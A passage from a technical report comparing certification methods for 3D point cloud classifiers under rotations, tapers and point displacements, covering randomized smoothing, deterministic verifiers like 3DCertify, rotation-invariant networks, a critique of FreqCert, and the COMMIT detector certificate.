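The mismatch between individual copies matters because the two collections of copies also have different distributions. To a first approximation, an attack about z rotates the square of random x- and y-angles within its plane, so it no longer covers the original square. For an attack of 10 degrees and fairly narrow noise, about 7% of the deployed copies fall outside the set that the theorem considers. Class A's share of the deployed vote could therefore be about 7 percentage points lower than the theorem implies. This could change the prediction for an object near the edge of its certified radius, but not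 for one with a large majority.

Gaussian noise of equal width on all three angles would reduce the mismatch, because rotation leaves its distribution unchanged. The uniform noise Pérez and colleagues chose makes sense for a single axis but is a disadvantage here. With either kind of noise, the two votes still agree exactly if the attacker rotates the object only about the x-axis.

Euler angles are also a poor measure of how far an object has turned. For example, turning an object 180 degrees about each of the three axes returns it to its original orientation. Chowdhury and colleagues generated equal turns about all three axes but left them out of their statistics because the overall rotation stops growing once each turn reaches about 90 degrees.

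### Tapers and linear maps

The taper in *3DeformRS* has two parameters, a and b, and scales the slice at height z by

1 + (½a² + b)z.

Two such tapers don't add because their factors multiply, as with the taper of Chu and colleagues, and because squares such as the a² term don't add either.

The mismatch is slight for small tapers, but the benchmark includes large ones. CurveNet's average radius on ModelNet40 is 1.09, and a taper with a = 0 and b = 1.09 shrinks the slice at height −0.92 almost to a point. If an attacker shrinks a slice to zero width, no further taper can widen it. The vote in the theorem instead applies tapers near 1.09 to the undamaged object, and in most of those copies the slice still has some width. The parameter certificate therefore depends on shape information that a deployed system no longer has.

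With linear maps, stretching an object by 20% and then by 30% enlarges it by 56%, while the theorem's vote uses the sum, 50%. Chu and colleagues' calculation accounts for this difference, so it needs wider noise to certify the same norm. A radius from 3DeformRS is therefore too large to serve as an input certificate for linear maps in general.

Rotations are an exception because, as the previous section showed, they move the centre of Gaussian noise on matrix entries without changing the noise's shape. So for a fixed σ, the parameter certificate for linear maps is also a valid input certificate for every rotation small enough to fit inside its radius. CurveNet's average radius of 0.26 on ModelNet40 corresponds to a rotation of about 10.5 degrees about any axis, and PointNet's 0.13 to about 5.3 degrees. These angles are smaller than the averages of 19.5 and 12 degrees in the benchmark's row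 for rotation about x, y and z, but a deployed system could rely on them.

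## Smoothing compared with deterministic verification

A smoothing certificate applies to a vote over the network's predictions on randomly transformed inputs, and it holds only with a stated confidence. A deterministic verifier analyzes the original network, and if its proof succeeds, the result is certain. 3DCertify, from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, was the first such verifier for point cloud transformations, and the TPC and 3DeformRS papers both compare their methods with it.

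In published results, smoothing does slightly better than deterministic verification for rotation about a fixed axis, and much better for twists, tapers and large point clouds. Part of the larger gap comes from differences in the test settings.

### Enclosing every rotated cloud

No one can run a network on infinitely many rotated clouds, so 3DCertify reasons about a region that contains them all.

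1. For each coordinate of each point, it finds two linear functions of the angle, one that never exceeds the true coordinate and one that never falls below it.
2. It pushes these bounds through the network layer by layer, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds.
3. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region, the proof is complete.

The first step uses a Taylor expansion. For a rotation by θ about the z-axis, with θ between −R and R, the new position of a point is

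(x − θy, y + θx, z) + error.

The first part is the tangent to the point's circular path at θ = 0. The error is ½θ² times a vector that depends on an unknown angle between 0 and θ. 3DCertify evaluates this formula over the whole range of angles and takes the extreme values. The table gives the resulting distance between the upper and lower bounds for the point (1, 0, 0).

| Range of rotation | Gap in x | Gap in y |
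|---|---|---|
| ±1° | 0.00015 | 0.000005 |
| ±10° | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| ±60° | 0.55 | 0.95 |

At ±60 degrees the bounds are far too loose to be useful, so 3DCertify splits the range into 60 pieces, each 2 degrees wide, and draws a new line for each. Every piece then has the small error of the ±1° row, and the proof must succeed on all 60.

The linear bounds also account for the fact that all the points turn by the same angle. A simpler method puts each coordinate in its own fixed interval, which allows the points to move independently. For rotations of up to 5 degrees about each of the three axes, the linear bounds certified 58.7% of the correctly classified objects, and the simpler method certified none.

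Lorenz and colleagues also tried DeepG3D, a slower method that searches for the tightest lines. It certified almost the same objects as the Taylor method. For twist, taper and rotation together, DeepG3D took 65 seconds to compute the bounds, while the Taylor method took 65 milliseconds. They suggest that the Taylor method could give certificates in real time, but these figures leave out the time needed to push the bounds through the network, which is about a minute or more for a cloud of 64 points.

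The network also seems to be where most of the precision is lost. The first step represents shear exactly, but 3DCertify still drops from certifying 93.5% of correctly classified objects at a shear of 0.02 to 70.7% at 0.03.

### Why more points make the bounds looser

The main difficulty is PointNet's maximum over the points. If one point has the largest value of a feature throughout the range, the verifier can use that point's value without losing precision. If several points could have the largest value, it has to account for all of them.

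For example, if points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the feature is the x-coordinate, the rightmost point starts with the maximum. A neighbour *a* degrees away overtakes it once the cloud rotates by more than *a*/2 degrees. For rotations of up to ±R degrees, every point within 2R degrees can therefore overtake the original rightmost point.

| Points | Contenders at ±1° | at ±3° | at ±10° |
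|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 35 | 113 |

The number of points that could supply a feature's maximum grows roughly in proportion to both the rotation angle and the total number of points. 3DCertify's PointNet has 1,024 such features, and its later layers combine their errors.

*Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* gives an example of how much is lost with two contenders. Suppose x₁ is between −1 and 0.25, x₂ is between 0 and 1, and y is the larger of the two. DeepPoly, the general-purpose verifier on which 3DCertify builds, uses the bounds

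x₂ ≤ y ≤ 1.

When x₂ is 0, y can't really exceed 0.25, but these bounds allow it to reach 1. 3DCertify computes the smallest convex region that contains all the possible values, and from it obtains

x₂ ≤ y ≤ 0.25 + 0.75x₂.

This cuts the gap to a quarter. The computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify splits the inputs into small groups, takes the maximum of each group, and then takes the maximum of those results. With groups of 4, 8 and 12, it certified the same share of objects for rotations of up to 3 degrees, but the average time rose from 56 to 119 seconds. Larger groups took more than three hours per point cloud.

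### The two methods side by side

The table compares the certified accuracy that Chu and colleagues report for TPC and 3DCertify on PointNets with 64 points. The last two columns come from 3DCertify's own results.

| Transformation | Range | TPC (%) | 3DCertify (%) | 3DCertify, objects out of 92 | Range split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z | ±20° | 84.2 | 81.8 | 89 | Yes |
| Rotation about z | ±60° | 83.8 | 81.0 | 88 | Yes |
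| Three Euler angles | ±2° | 81.4 | 61.6 | 67 | Yes |
| Three Euler angles | ±5° | 69.2 | 49.6 | 54 | Yes |
| Shear | 0.03 | 83.4 | 59.8 | 65 | No |
| Twist | ±20° | 83.8 | 20.3 | 22 | No |
| Taper | ±0.1 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 75 | No |
| Taper | ±0.2 | 76.5 | 23.9 | 26 | No |
| Twist, taper and rotation | ±20°, ±0.2, ±1° | 63.1 | 4.6 | 5 | No |

3DCertify's results are percentages of the objects that the network classified correctly in a random sample of 100. For clouds of 64 points, each percentage corresponds to a whole number of objects out of 92, so the network must have classified 92 of the 100 correctly. Chu and colleagues multiply each percentage by about 0.846, which is probably the network's accuracy on a larger test set. On the sample, 3DCertify certified 88 of the 100 objects for rotations of up to 60 degrees, more than TPC's 83.8%. The conversion is still reasonable because the sample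 seems easier than average.

A difference of 2.8 percentage points means little with so few objects. If 88 of 92 objects pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 99%. Chu and colleagues also used a random subset of the test set but don't give its size.

The reported certified ratios at ±60 degrees are 98.1% for TPC and 95.7% for 3DCertify, but they measure different things. TPC's ratio includes stable wrong answers, while 3DCertify's is the share of correctly classified objects whose correct answer is certified. TPC certified 83.8% of objects correctly, 14.3% had a stable wrong answer and 1.9% had no certificate. At most 85.7% (83.8% plus 1.9%) were therefore classified correctly to begin with, so on 3DCertify's measure TPC's ratio is at least 97.8%, still about 2 points higher than 3DCertify's.

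### Splitting and training

The large gaps for twist and taper need more caution, because 3DCertify seems to have tested these transformations without splitting the range. The paper doesn't say so directly, but its results for three Euler angles make it likely. These results are 8.7% for angles of up to 1.5 degrees in the table that includes twist and taper, and 72.8% for up to 2 degrees in the table with splitting.

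Splitting should help with twist as well. 3DCertify certified 70 of 92 objects for twists of up to 10 degrees, but only 22 for up to 20. Since twists add, the range from 0 to 20 degrees is the same as ±10 degrees around an object already twisted by 10. If the network recognises slightly twisted objects about as well as untwisted ones, 3DCertify could certify close to 70 objects by splitting the ±20° range in half, and might certify more with narrower pieces. A smoothing certificate would probably still cover more objects, but not four times as many.

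TPC's networks were also trained on each transformation, whereas 3DCertify's PointNet was trained only on rotation about the vertical axis. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap in twist, because the same PointNet design with 3DCertify's weights had an average certified radius of 142 degrees per unit of height in *3DeformRS*.

Reusing the weights makes the comparison cleaner. Pérez and colleagues also ran 3DCertify on its own 64-point network for rotations about the two horizontal axes. 3DCertify certified 79% and 84% of objects at 10 degrees, and 54% and 67% at 15 degrees. They describe their own certificates as comparable or better. The comparison still favors smoothing in one way, because they tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the largest radius for each object.

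The results are again close for part segmentation. Chu and colleagues report 86.1% of points certified for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 84.8% for 3DCertify.

TPC still leads by about 20 points for three Euler angles, even though 3DCertify split the range. Both methods need much more computation as the range widens. For 3DCertify, covering ±5 degrees with 2-degree pieces takes 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 proofs, and ±15 degrees would take 3,375. TPC's grid of rotations grows in the same way, although each grid point needs thousands of quick network runs instead of one slow proof.

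As with TPC's grid, an object without a certificate isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these figures can't show which network is actually more robust.

### From 16 points to 1,024

Varying the number of points gives a clearer result. The next table covers rotations of up to 3 degrees about the z-axis. Both rows use the same network weights and give percentages of correctly classified objects.

| Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
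|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DCertify | 97.5 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 37.1 |
| 3DeformRS | 98.8 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.8 | 100 |

TPC's certified accuracy also rises with the number of points, from about 83% with 16 points to 90.5% with 1,024, while 3DCertify's falls from 75.4% to 32.3%. For rotations over the full circle, TPC's certified accuracy rises from 73.6% to 83.8%. More points make the shape easier to recognise without weakening the smoothing certificate.

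Loose bounds on the maximum are the likely cause of 3DCertify's fall. DeepPoly's simpler bounds do even worse, with 28.1% at 1,024 points. The networks themselves can't explain the fall, because the smoothed versions do so well with the same weights. The smoothed vote is a different classifier from the original network, but a network that often failed within 3 degrees would be unlikely to produce such one-sided votes.

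3DCertify also ran these tests without splitting the range. When Pérez and colleagues split the same range into 2-degree pieces at 64 points, 3DCertify's result rose to 99%. Splitting would probably improve the result at 1,024 points as well, though the table of contenders suggests that much narrower pieces might be necessary.

The fall was small for a segmentation network that 3DCertify also verified. This network takes the maximum over only 128 features and gives its final layers information about each point. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, 3DCertify certified 96.5% of the correctly labelled points in clouds of 64 points and 95.5% in clouds of 1,024.

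### Certification time

Pérez and colleagues report that 3DCertify takes about 13,000 seconds on a CPU for rotations of up to 1 degree and about 89,000 seconds for up to 10 degrees. 3DeformRS takes about 40 seconds per noise level on the same CPU, regardless of rotation size, and 7 to 8 seconds on a GPU.

The paper doesn't state whether these times are for one cloud or for the whole test, but they are almost certainly totals for about 100 clouds. Divided among 100 clouds, the 13,000 seconds for ±1 degree is 130 seconds each. That is close to the 56 to 119 seconds per cloud that Lorenz and colleagues measured for ±3 degrees, and both ranges are handled as a single piece. If so, 3DCertify takes between about 2 and 15 minutes per cloud, and 3DeformRS takes about 0.4 seconds per cloud for each noise level.

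Pérez and colleagues describe their method as 3 to 20 times faster, a figure that assumes 100 noise levels. They used at most 18, which would make it about 18 to 120 times faster. A user who chose one noise level in advance would save far more time.

Running time also helps explain a gap in the published comparison. Chu and colleagues leave 3DCertify's result for rotation over the full circle blank because they consider it a setting the method can't scale to. In principle, 3DCertify could cover the circle with 180 pieces, which would take about five and a half hours per cloud at the speed Pérez and colleagues measured for rotations about the z-axis. The pieces are independent, so they could run on many processors at once.

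After certification, the original network needs only one run for each new prediction, while a smoothed classifier needs a batch of runs even if no one asks for a certificate.

### Small displacements and newer verifiers

Deterministic verification did better than smoothing on one task in these papers. When an attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.01, 3DCertify, the deterministic method, has a certified accuracy of 70.9% with 64 points and 67.0% with 256, compared with 64.4% and 47.0% for TPC, which uses smoothing. Smoothing with coordinate noise certifies a Euclidean distance over the whole cloud, so covering changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate requires a certified radius of 0.14 for 64 points and 0.28 for 256.

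3DCertify used provable training, which rewards a network during training for having tight bounds. It certified no objects for an ordinary PointNet with 64 points. Provable training raised the share to 91.4% of correctly classified objects but lowered plain accuracy from 85.7% to 77.6%. With provable training and 2,048 points, 3DCertify certified 94.9% of correctly classified objects, and plain accuracy was 77.4%.

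These certificates also cover very small rotations, because rotating the cloud by up to 0.57 degrees about any axis changes no coordinate of a point in the unit ball by more than 0.01. A verifier could cover a larger range of rotations by certifying many rotated copies of the cloud. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* doesn't test this approach, but it seems promising for large clouds.

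Later verifiers have mostly improved the handling of small displacements. *3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended verification to the complete PointNet, including the alignment module that 3DCertify had left out. In that module, the coordinates and the matrix that multiplies them both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. 3DVerifier does this with closed-form linear functions. Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds and verification that is orders of magnitude faster for large networks. The method covers only displacements of individual points, not rotation.

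Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, improved the bound on the maximum. Their verifier, MaxLin, finds the input with the highest possible value, u₁, and the next highest possible value among the others, u₂. If the first input is x and its lowest possible value is l, the upper bound is usually

y ≤ u₂ + (x − l)(u₁ − u₂)/(u₁ − l).

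In the example with two contenders, MaxLin's single formula gives 0.25 + 0.75x₂, the same bound that 3DCertify finds by computing a convex region. MaxLin does this without dividing the points into groups.

For clouds of 64 points and displacements of up to 0.005, MaxLin raised the share of certified objects from 40.7% to 47.7% and cut the time per cloud from 96 to 37 seconds. It was also faster for clouds of 256 points, but both verifiers certified only 4.5%. These networks had ordinary training, so provable training made a much larger difference than the better bound. Xiao and colleagues say that MaxLin can also handle 3D transformations, but they report no results for rotation.

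Methods for other kinds of input might also help. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single line in the first step with several connected ones to follow a rotation's effect on an image more closely. The benefit for point clouds would probably be small, since most of the precision is lost inside the network. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses probabilistic estimates to tighten the range of values there. For a point cloud, this could give a guarantee for the original network, but the guarantee would no longer be certain.

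*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) still describes a trade-off between scalability and precision in formal verification. These newer papers document progress on small displacements, but none reports a rotation result for point clouds, so this report uses 3DCertify's 2021 figures as the deterministic benchmark for rotation.

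## Networks that ignore rotation by construction

Some networks are built to give the same answer at every orientation, so they need no certificate for rotation alone. This invariance does not protect them when an attacker also moves some of the object's points, or when sensor noise does. A certificate for such a network can therefore rely on the design for rotation and use noise added to the coordinates to cover the point movements.

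### Invariance and canonical poses

The *orbit* of a point cloud is the set of all its rotated copies. A classifier is *invariant* to rotation if its output is the same for every cloud in an orbit. One way to achieve this is to give the network only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances and angles between points. Another is to rotate every cloud to a *canonical pose*, a single representative of its orbit, before running the network.

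The usual canonical pose comes from principal component analysis. This method centres the cloud, then finds the direction in which the points spread out most and the two perpendicular directions with the next largest spreads. These three principal axes turn with the object, so the points' coordinates along them stay the same.

But each axis can point in either of two directions, so the three axes give eight possible poses, four of which are mirror images of the object. Schuchardt and Günnemann run a PointNet on all eight and average the outputs. The network therefore also ignores reflection and gives the same output for a left shoe as for its mirror image, a right shoe. Another of their networks uses only the four poses that are true rotations.

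Ties between spreads are harder to handle. A square table spreads equally in both horizontal directions, so any two perpendicular directions in the tabletop can serve as its axes. When two spreads agree to within about one part in 100,000, Schuchardt and Günnemann also try every order of the axes, which gives 48 poses. These poses still don't cover axes that point towards the table's corners instead of its sides. With an exact tie, rounding errors determine which axes the program finds, so the answer may depend on the table's orientation.

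Near-ties in variance make the pose sensitive to small displacements of the points. Suppose the variances along the two horizontal axes are 0.201 and 0.200. Moving the points just enough to create a covariance of 0.001 between these directions turns the axes by about 32 degrees. The random noise used in smoothing almost always breaks exact ties, but it doesn't remove this sensitivity.

Rotation-invariant networks also discard orientation when it would help classification. Schuchardt and Günnemann had to merge the digits 6 and 9 into one class because no rotation-invariant network can separate them. For objects that normally stand upright, a compromise is to make the network invariant only to rotations about the vertical axis.

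### The cost in noise robustness

Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much ten networks' internal representations of an object changed under rotation and under noise. The table shows how much cosine similarity dropped on ModelNet40 when rotation about the vertical axis increased from 80 to 120 degrees, and when σ for coordinate noise increased from 0.005 to 0.05. The RI networks use rotation-invariant features. The VN (Vector Neuron) networks use features that are 3D vectors and rotate with the object.

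| Network | Drop under rotation | Drop under noise |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.259 | 0.143 |
| DGCNN | 0.169 | 0.105 |
| PointTransformer | 0.092 | 0.149 |
| PointNet++ | 0.066 | 0.454 |
| PointMLP | 0.024 | 0.264 |
| RISurConv | 0.002 | 0.529 |
| RIConv | about 0 | 0.447 |
| RIConv++ | about 0 | 0.537 |
| VN-PointNet | about 0 | 0.332 |
| VN-DGCNN | about 0 | 0.154 |

The three RI networks are among the most sensitive to noise, and Chowdhury and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they aligned clouds to their principal axes. This matters for smoothing, which relies on the network's predictions on noisy clouds. But VN-DGCNN does about as well as PointTransformer on this dataset, and retraining RIConv++ on altered objects raised its accuracy under noise by 45 to 53 percentage points. Smoothed networks normally train on noisy clouds, so they may avoid much of this sensitivity.

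The networks also differ in how exact their invariance is in practice. Over 144 combinations of axis and angle, VN-PointNet's accuracy was always 87.3% and VN-DGCNN's was always 84.3%, while RIConv++'s ranged from 90.7% to 94.7%. RIConv++ must therefore have classified at least 12 of the 300 test objects correctly at some rotations and incorrectly at others, which a deterministic, exactly invariant network can't do.

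Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless describe this invariance as exact. Random choices inside the network, such as which points to sample, could explain the variation. Such choices wouldn't invalidate a smoothing certificate as long as their probabilities didn't depend on orientation, because the vote averages over them. But a statistical test detected variation with angle in the representations of RIConv++ and RISurConv on every dataset and axis, and detected none in those of RIConv or the VN networks. RIConv++ and RISurConv may therefore also have a small systematic dependence on orientation.

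### Extending a certified ball to every orientation

Schuchardt and Günnemann combine exact invariance with ordinary coordinate noise. Their first step is to show that smoothing preserves the invariance. Write RX for the cloud X with every point rotated by R, and let E be the random noise. The base classifier h votes on RX + E. Since the noise is equally wide in every direction, E has the same distribution as RE, so the votes have the same distribution as

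h(RX + RE) = h(R(X + E)) = h(X + E).

The smoothed classifier therefore makes the same prediction on RX as on X. This would not hold if the noise were wider along one axis than the others.

The second step uses the ball that Cohen and colleagues' theorem certifies around X, with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every cloud in the ball gets the answer A, and by invariance so does every rotated copy of it. An altered cloud X′ is therefore safe if some rotation brings it close enough to X:

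min over R of ‖RX′ − X‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the *orbit-based certificate*. It doesn't matter whether the attacker rotates the cloud before or after moving the points, since rotation preserves distances.

To check a particular X′, a program can find the best rotation directly.

1. Multiply each altered point x′ᵢ by the transpose of its original xᵢ, and add up the resulting 3×3 matrices to get M = Σ x′ᵢxᵢᵀ.
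2. Compute the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ.
3. Set R = VDUᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and either 1 or −1. Choose the last sign so that R is a rotation and not a reflection.

The deployed classifier never needs this alignment. It just votes on whatever cloud it receives.

The same argument works for other invariances. If the network ignores position, the average displacement of the points does not count toward the distance. If it ignores the order of the points, as PointNet does, a matching algorithm can pair up the points before measuring the distance. Finding the best rotation and pairing together is hard, but an approximate solution is still safe to use, because the certificate holds if that solution brings X′ inside the ball.

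Take a ModelNet40 cloud of 1,024 points with a norm ‖X‖ of 19.17, the average in Schuchardt and Günnemann's test set, and suppose it spreads equally in all directions. Rotating it by 30 degrees moves it a distance of

2 sin(15°) × √(2/3) × 19.17 ≈ 8.1.

An attacker then moves the points by a total distance of 0.1. If σ is 0.1 and p_A is 0.99, the certified radius is 0.23. The altered cloud is about 35 times that distance from the original, so the ordinary certificate doesn't cover it. For this object, that certificate covers rotations of only about 0.9 degrees. But undoing the rotation leaves a distance of 0.1, well within the certified radius. Without invariance, σ would have to be about 3.5, several times the radius of the object, to cover the 30-degree rotation.

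The orbit-based certificate also takes much less computation than a grid of rotations. Schuchardt and Günnemann use 10,000 noisy copies per certificate. With eight poses per copy, that makes 80,000 PointNet runs, compared with 126 million for the TPC grid that covers 10 degrees. They report that 11,000 noisy copies take 1.59 seconds with PointNet and 24.9 seconds with DGCNN on one GPU.

### The best possible certificate

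The orbit-based certificate is still based on a worst case that can't occur with an invariant network. In the proof for ordinary smoothing, the worst classifier has a flat boundary, so rotating a cloud can move it across the boundary and change its predicted class.

Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore restrict the worst case to invariant classifiers, which must give a single answer to each orbit. The Neyman–Pearson argument then compares the probabilities of whole orbits instead of individual clouds. For a noisy cloud Z, the relevant quantity is

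β_X(Z) = the average over all rotations R of exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²),

where ⟨RZ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The worst invariant classifier answers A when β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) is below a threshold, chosen so that A's share of the votes at X is exactly p_A. The altered cloud X′ is safe if this classifier still answers A more than half the time on noisy copies of X′.

For 2D clouds, the average over rotations is a Bessel function, which computers can evaluate quickly. For 3D clouds, it requires numerical integration. Estimating the threshold and the final share takes additional random samples, but these don't involve the network. The calculation takes about 0.05 seconds per certificate in 2D and 6.3 seconds in 3D.

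This certificate is *tight*, meaning that no stronger one can be derived from the vote share and the invariance alone. It is identical to the orbit-based certificate for invariance to position and strictly stronger for invariance to rotation, except when X′ is a rotated copy of X, a case both certificates cover.

The gain is large only when the noise is large compared with the object. In one example, σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.8 and the cloud's norm is 0.01. If an attacker rescales the cloud, the orbit-based certificate covers a distance of about 0.4 and the tight one covers 0.73. The noise almost completely hides the orientation of such a small cloud, so an invariant classifier can hardly exploit the direction of the attack. The orientation of a larger cloud stays visible, so a worst-case invariant classifier can align the noisy cloud with the original and use nearly the same flat boundary as before.

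Real point clouds are in the second group. The smoothed networks kept an accuracy of at least 50% only for σ up to about 0.25, while the average norm was 10.67 for MNIST and 19.17 for ModelNet40. (MNIST consists of handwritten digits, which Schuchardt and Günnemann turned into flat clouds of 1,024 points.)

They tested the certificates by moving the points of each test object in a random direction by a total distance of 0.1 and then rotating the result by up to 10 degrees. They made ten altered copies per object at each angle, with σ = 0.1. The share of copies that the ordinary certificate covered fell almost to zero at 2 degrees. This fits the geometry, since even with a unanimous vote that certificate covers only about 1.2 degrees for an average ModelNet40 object. The shares for the orbit-based and tight certificates barely changed with the angle. In additional MNIST tests, these shares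 stayed constant up to 90 degrees.

The tight certificate covered no copies that the orbit-based one missed, so the simpler orbit-based method is enough in practice. Invariance to position made more difference. When an attacker rescaled MNIST digits and σ was 0.2, rotation invariance alone gave no certificates beyond a distance of about 0.62. Adding invariance to position extended some of them to 0.8, because rescaling an off-centre cloud also shifts it, and that shift no longer counts towards the distance.

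### Outputs that should rotate with the input

Some outputs should change when the input rotates. If a network predicts the forces on a molecule's atoms, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces in the same way. A function with this property is *equivariant*. For such a task, a certificate that the output stays constant under rotation would prove the network wrong.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, give a definition that allows for this. Suppose an attacker moves the points of x slightly to get x′ and then applies a rotation g. To judge the prediction f(gx′), first undo the rotation on the output and then compare the result with f(x). The prediction is robust if

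distance( f(x), g⁻¹f(gx′) ) ≤ δ

for every rotation g and every x′ within a distance ε of x.

If the network is equivariant, f(gx′) equals g f(x′), so the rotation cancels and only the distance between f(x) and f(x′) remains. An ordinary certificate for small displacements is then enough. The orbit-based certificate is the special case in which the output is a class label that rotation does not change.

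Smoothing has to combine the outputs in a way that preserves the equivariance. Taking the median of each coordinate doesn't work for rotations, because the result depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use *center smoothing*, which looks for the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs and returns its centre. Rotating all the outputs rotates the ball and its centre with them.

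They tested this on eight molecules with DimeNet++, an equivariant network that predicts forces. For displacements of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified limit on the change in forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test error. However, 2 femtometres is a fifty-thousandth of an ångström, and neighbouring atoms are typically about one ångström or more apart. A guarantee for such small displacements is mainly useful against small numerical errors in a simulation.

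The limit on the forces grew roughly in proportion to σ. If that pattern holds exactly, a certificate for 200 femtometres would allow changes 8 to 50 times larger than the test errors. SphereNet predicted the forces more accurately than SchNet, but its certified limits were more than ten times looser.

*Certified World Models* (2026) uses equivariance in a model that predicts how a synthetic cloud of 24 points moves. Equivariance makes the model's error the same at every orientation, though not necessarily small. The guarantee extends from rotations in a plane to SO(3), but the accuracy test was inconclusive. The equivariant model's error was about 0.57, while an ordinary network had errors of 0.43 to 1.09 at orientations far from its training data.

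### Does coordinate noise certify point clouds poorly?

The invariance-aware certificates all extend a certified ball, which so far has been obtained by adding noise to the points' coordinates. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, published in November 2025, argues that this noise can't reliably certify point clouds and proposes a different method, FreqCert.

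The smoothing guarantee holds even when moving points slightly changes which points are neighbours or changes the result of preprocessing, so the theoretical argument against it fails. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so neighbour searches and preprocessing can be part of it. The noise must be added before these steps, and the number of points must stay the same, as it does in the attacks that FreqCert is meant to resist.

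The experimental argument for FreqCert is that it certified some objects up to a distance of 0.12, while smoothing certified none beyond 0.02. But the smoothing baseline used a σ of 0.5, and at that σ a radius of at most 0.02 means that no correctly classified object had a p_A above 51.6%. The base classifier barely worked on the noisy clouds, perhaps because it hadn't been trained for so much noise.

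Other experiments show that smoothing can do much better. At σ = 0.05, Schuchardt and colleagues report accuracies of 88% for a smoothed PointNet and 90.4% for a smoothed DGCNN. At σ = 0.25, the accuracies fall to 75.5% and 79.9%. Across these noise levels, they certify distances of up to 0.8. Chu and colleagues also certify most objects at a distance of 0.1, even with only 64 points per cloud. Smoothing could still improve, since 3DVerifier certifies an average distance of 0.959 for PointNet without any noise.

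FreqCert replaces the noise with a vote over parts of the cloud.

1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer points.
2. Compute the frequencies of this network of links. These are patterns over the points, ordered from those that vary slowly across the shape to those that vary quickly. Keep the first 128.
3. Find each point's strongest frequency.
4. Divide the frequencies into 32 overlapping bands. For each band, draw 128 points at random, favouring those whose strongest frequency is close to the centre of the band.
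5. Classify the 32 smaller clouds and take the majority answer.

Rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it doesn't affect the links or the frequencies. If the classifier in step 5 is rotation-invariant, a valid certificate of this kind would extend to every orientation, as the smoothing ball does.

But the published proof doesn't establish a valid certificate. Its argument is that small displacements leave most points in the same bands, so most of the smaller clouds keep their labels. Even if every point stays in its band, the classifier receives different coordinates because the points have moved, and it may give a different answer. The proof doesn't rule this out.

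The formula for the radius also has errors. It depends on each point's *margin*, the gap between its strongest frequency and the nearest band centre. By the proof's own condition, a point with margin g can change bands once it moves by

gΔλ / (4√K),

where K is 128 and Δλ is a gap between neighbouring eigenvalues. Combining this condition over several points should keep the factor Δλ/(4√K), but the published radius has Δλ√K/8, which is 64 times larger.

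The formula also probably gives a radius of zero for a cloud of 1,024 points. With 128 frequencies and 32 bands, the band centres fall exactly on frequencies 2, 6, 10 and so on, and a point at one of these has a margin of zero. The radius depends on at most the 16 smallest margins, and at least 16 of the 1,024 points probably have a margin of zero. The radii in the experiments must therefore have come from a different calculation, or from clouds with an unusual spread of frequencies.

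FreqCert held up well against actual attacks, with accuracy above 70% at a distance of 1.0. It may be a good practical defence, but without a corrected proof it can't replace coordinate noise in a certificate for either an invariant network or a grid of rotations.

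## A turning car seen by LiDAR and camera

The rotation certificates so far apply to stored point clouds, not to new LiDAR scans of a real object that has turned.

A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide is directly ahead of the sensor and facing away from it, so the scan contains its rear but neither side. If the car turns by 30 degrees, its outline widens from 1.8 metres to about 3.8, and roughly twice as many laser pulses hit it. About 59% of the new outline is the side of the car, which was missing from the first scan. The car also blocks a different part of the street behind it. The number of returns falls with the square of the distance, so a car at 15 metres produces less than half as many as it does at 10.

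This rules out parameter noise for a system on the road. A smoothed detector would have to turn the car in the scan by random angles, but the scan has no data on the car's hidden surfaces. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses coordinate noise and a grid of tested parameters, as Chu and colleagues did for rotation about any axis.

### What COMMIT certifies

COMMIT applies to detectors that draw a 3D box around each vehicle and give it a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some use a camera, some use LiDAR, and *fused* detectors use both. The attacker may turn the vehicle ahead by up to 30 degrees in either direction, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away. Either action changes both the image and the scan. The attacker can choose the worst angle or distance but can't alter anything else.

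Huang and colleagues set two separate goals:

- Detection: the confidence score for the vehicle stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.8.
- Location: the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. The measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The main threshold is 0.5, which a box of the right size just reaches if it is off by a third of the car's length.

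Since the outputs are numbers, the smoothed detector can't take a majority vote. It adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and every point coordinate, runs the detector on many noisy copies, and takes the median of each output. The proof then bounds how far a median can move. Suppose an untested input differs from a tested one by at most M_x in the image and M_p in the point cloud, and the noise widths are σ_x and σ_p. Let

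s = √( M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p² ).

The median score on the untested input is at least as high as the score at percentile Φ(−s) on the tested one. If s is 1, that is the 16th percentile. If s is 2, it is roughly the 2nd, so nearly all the noisy copies must score above the threshold.

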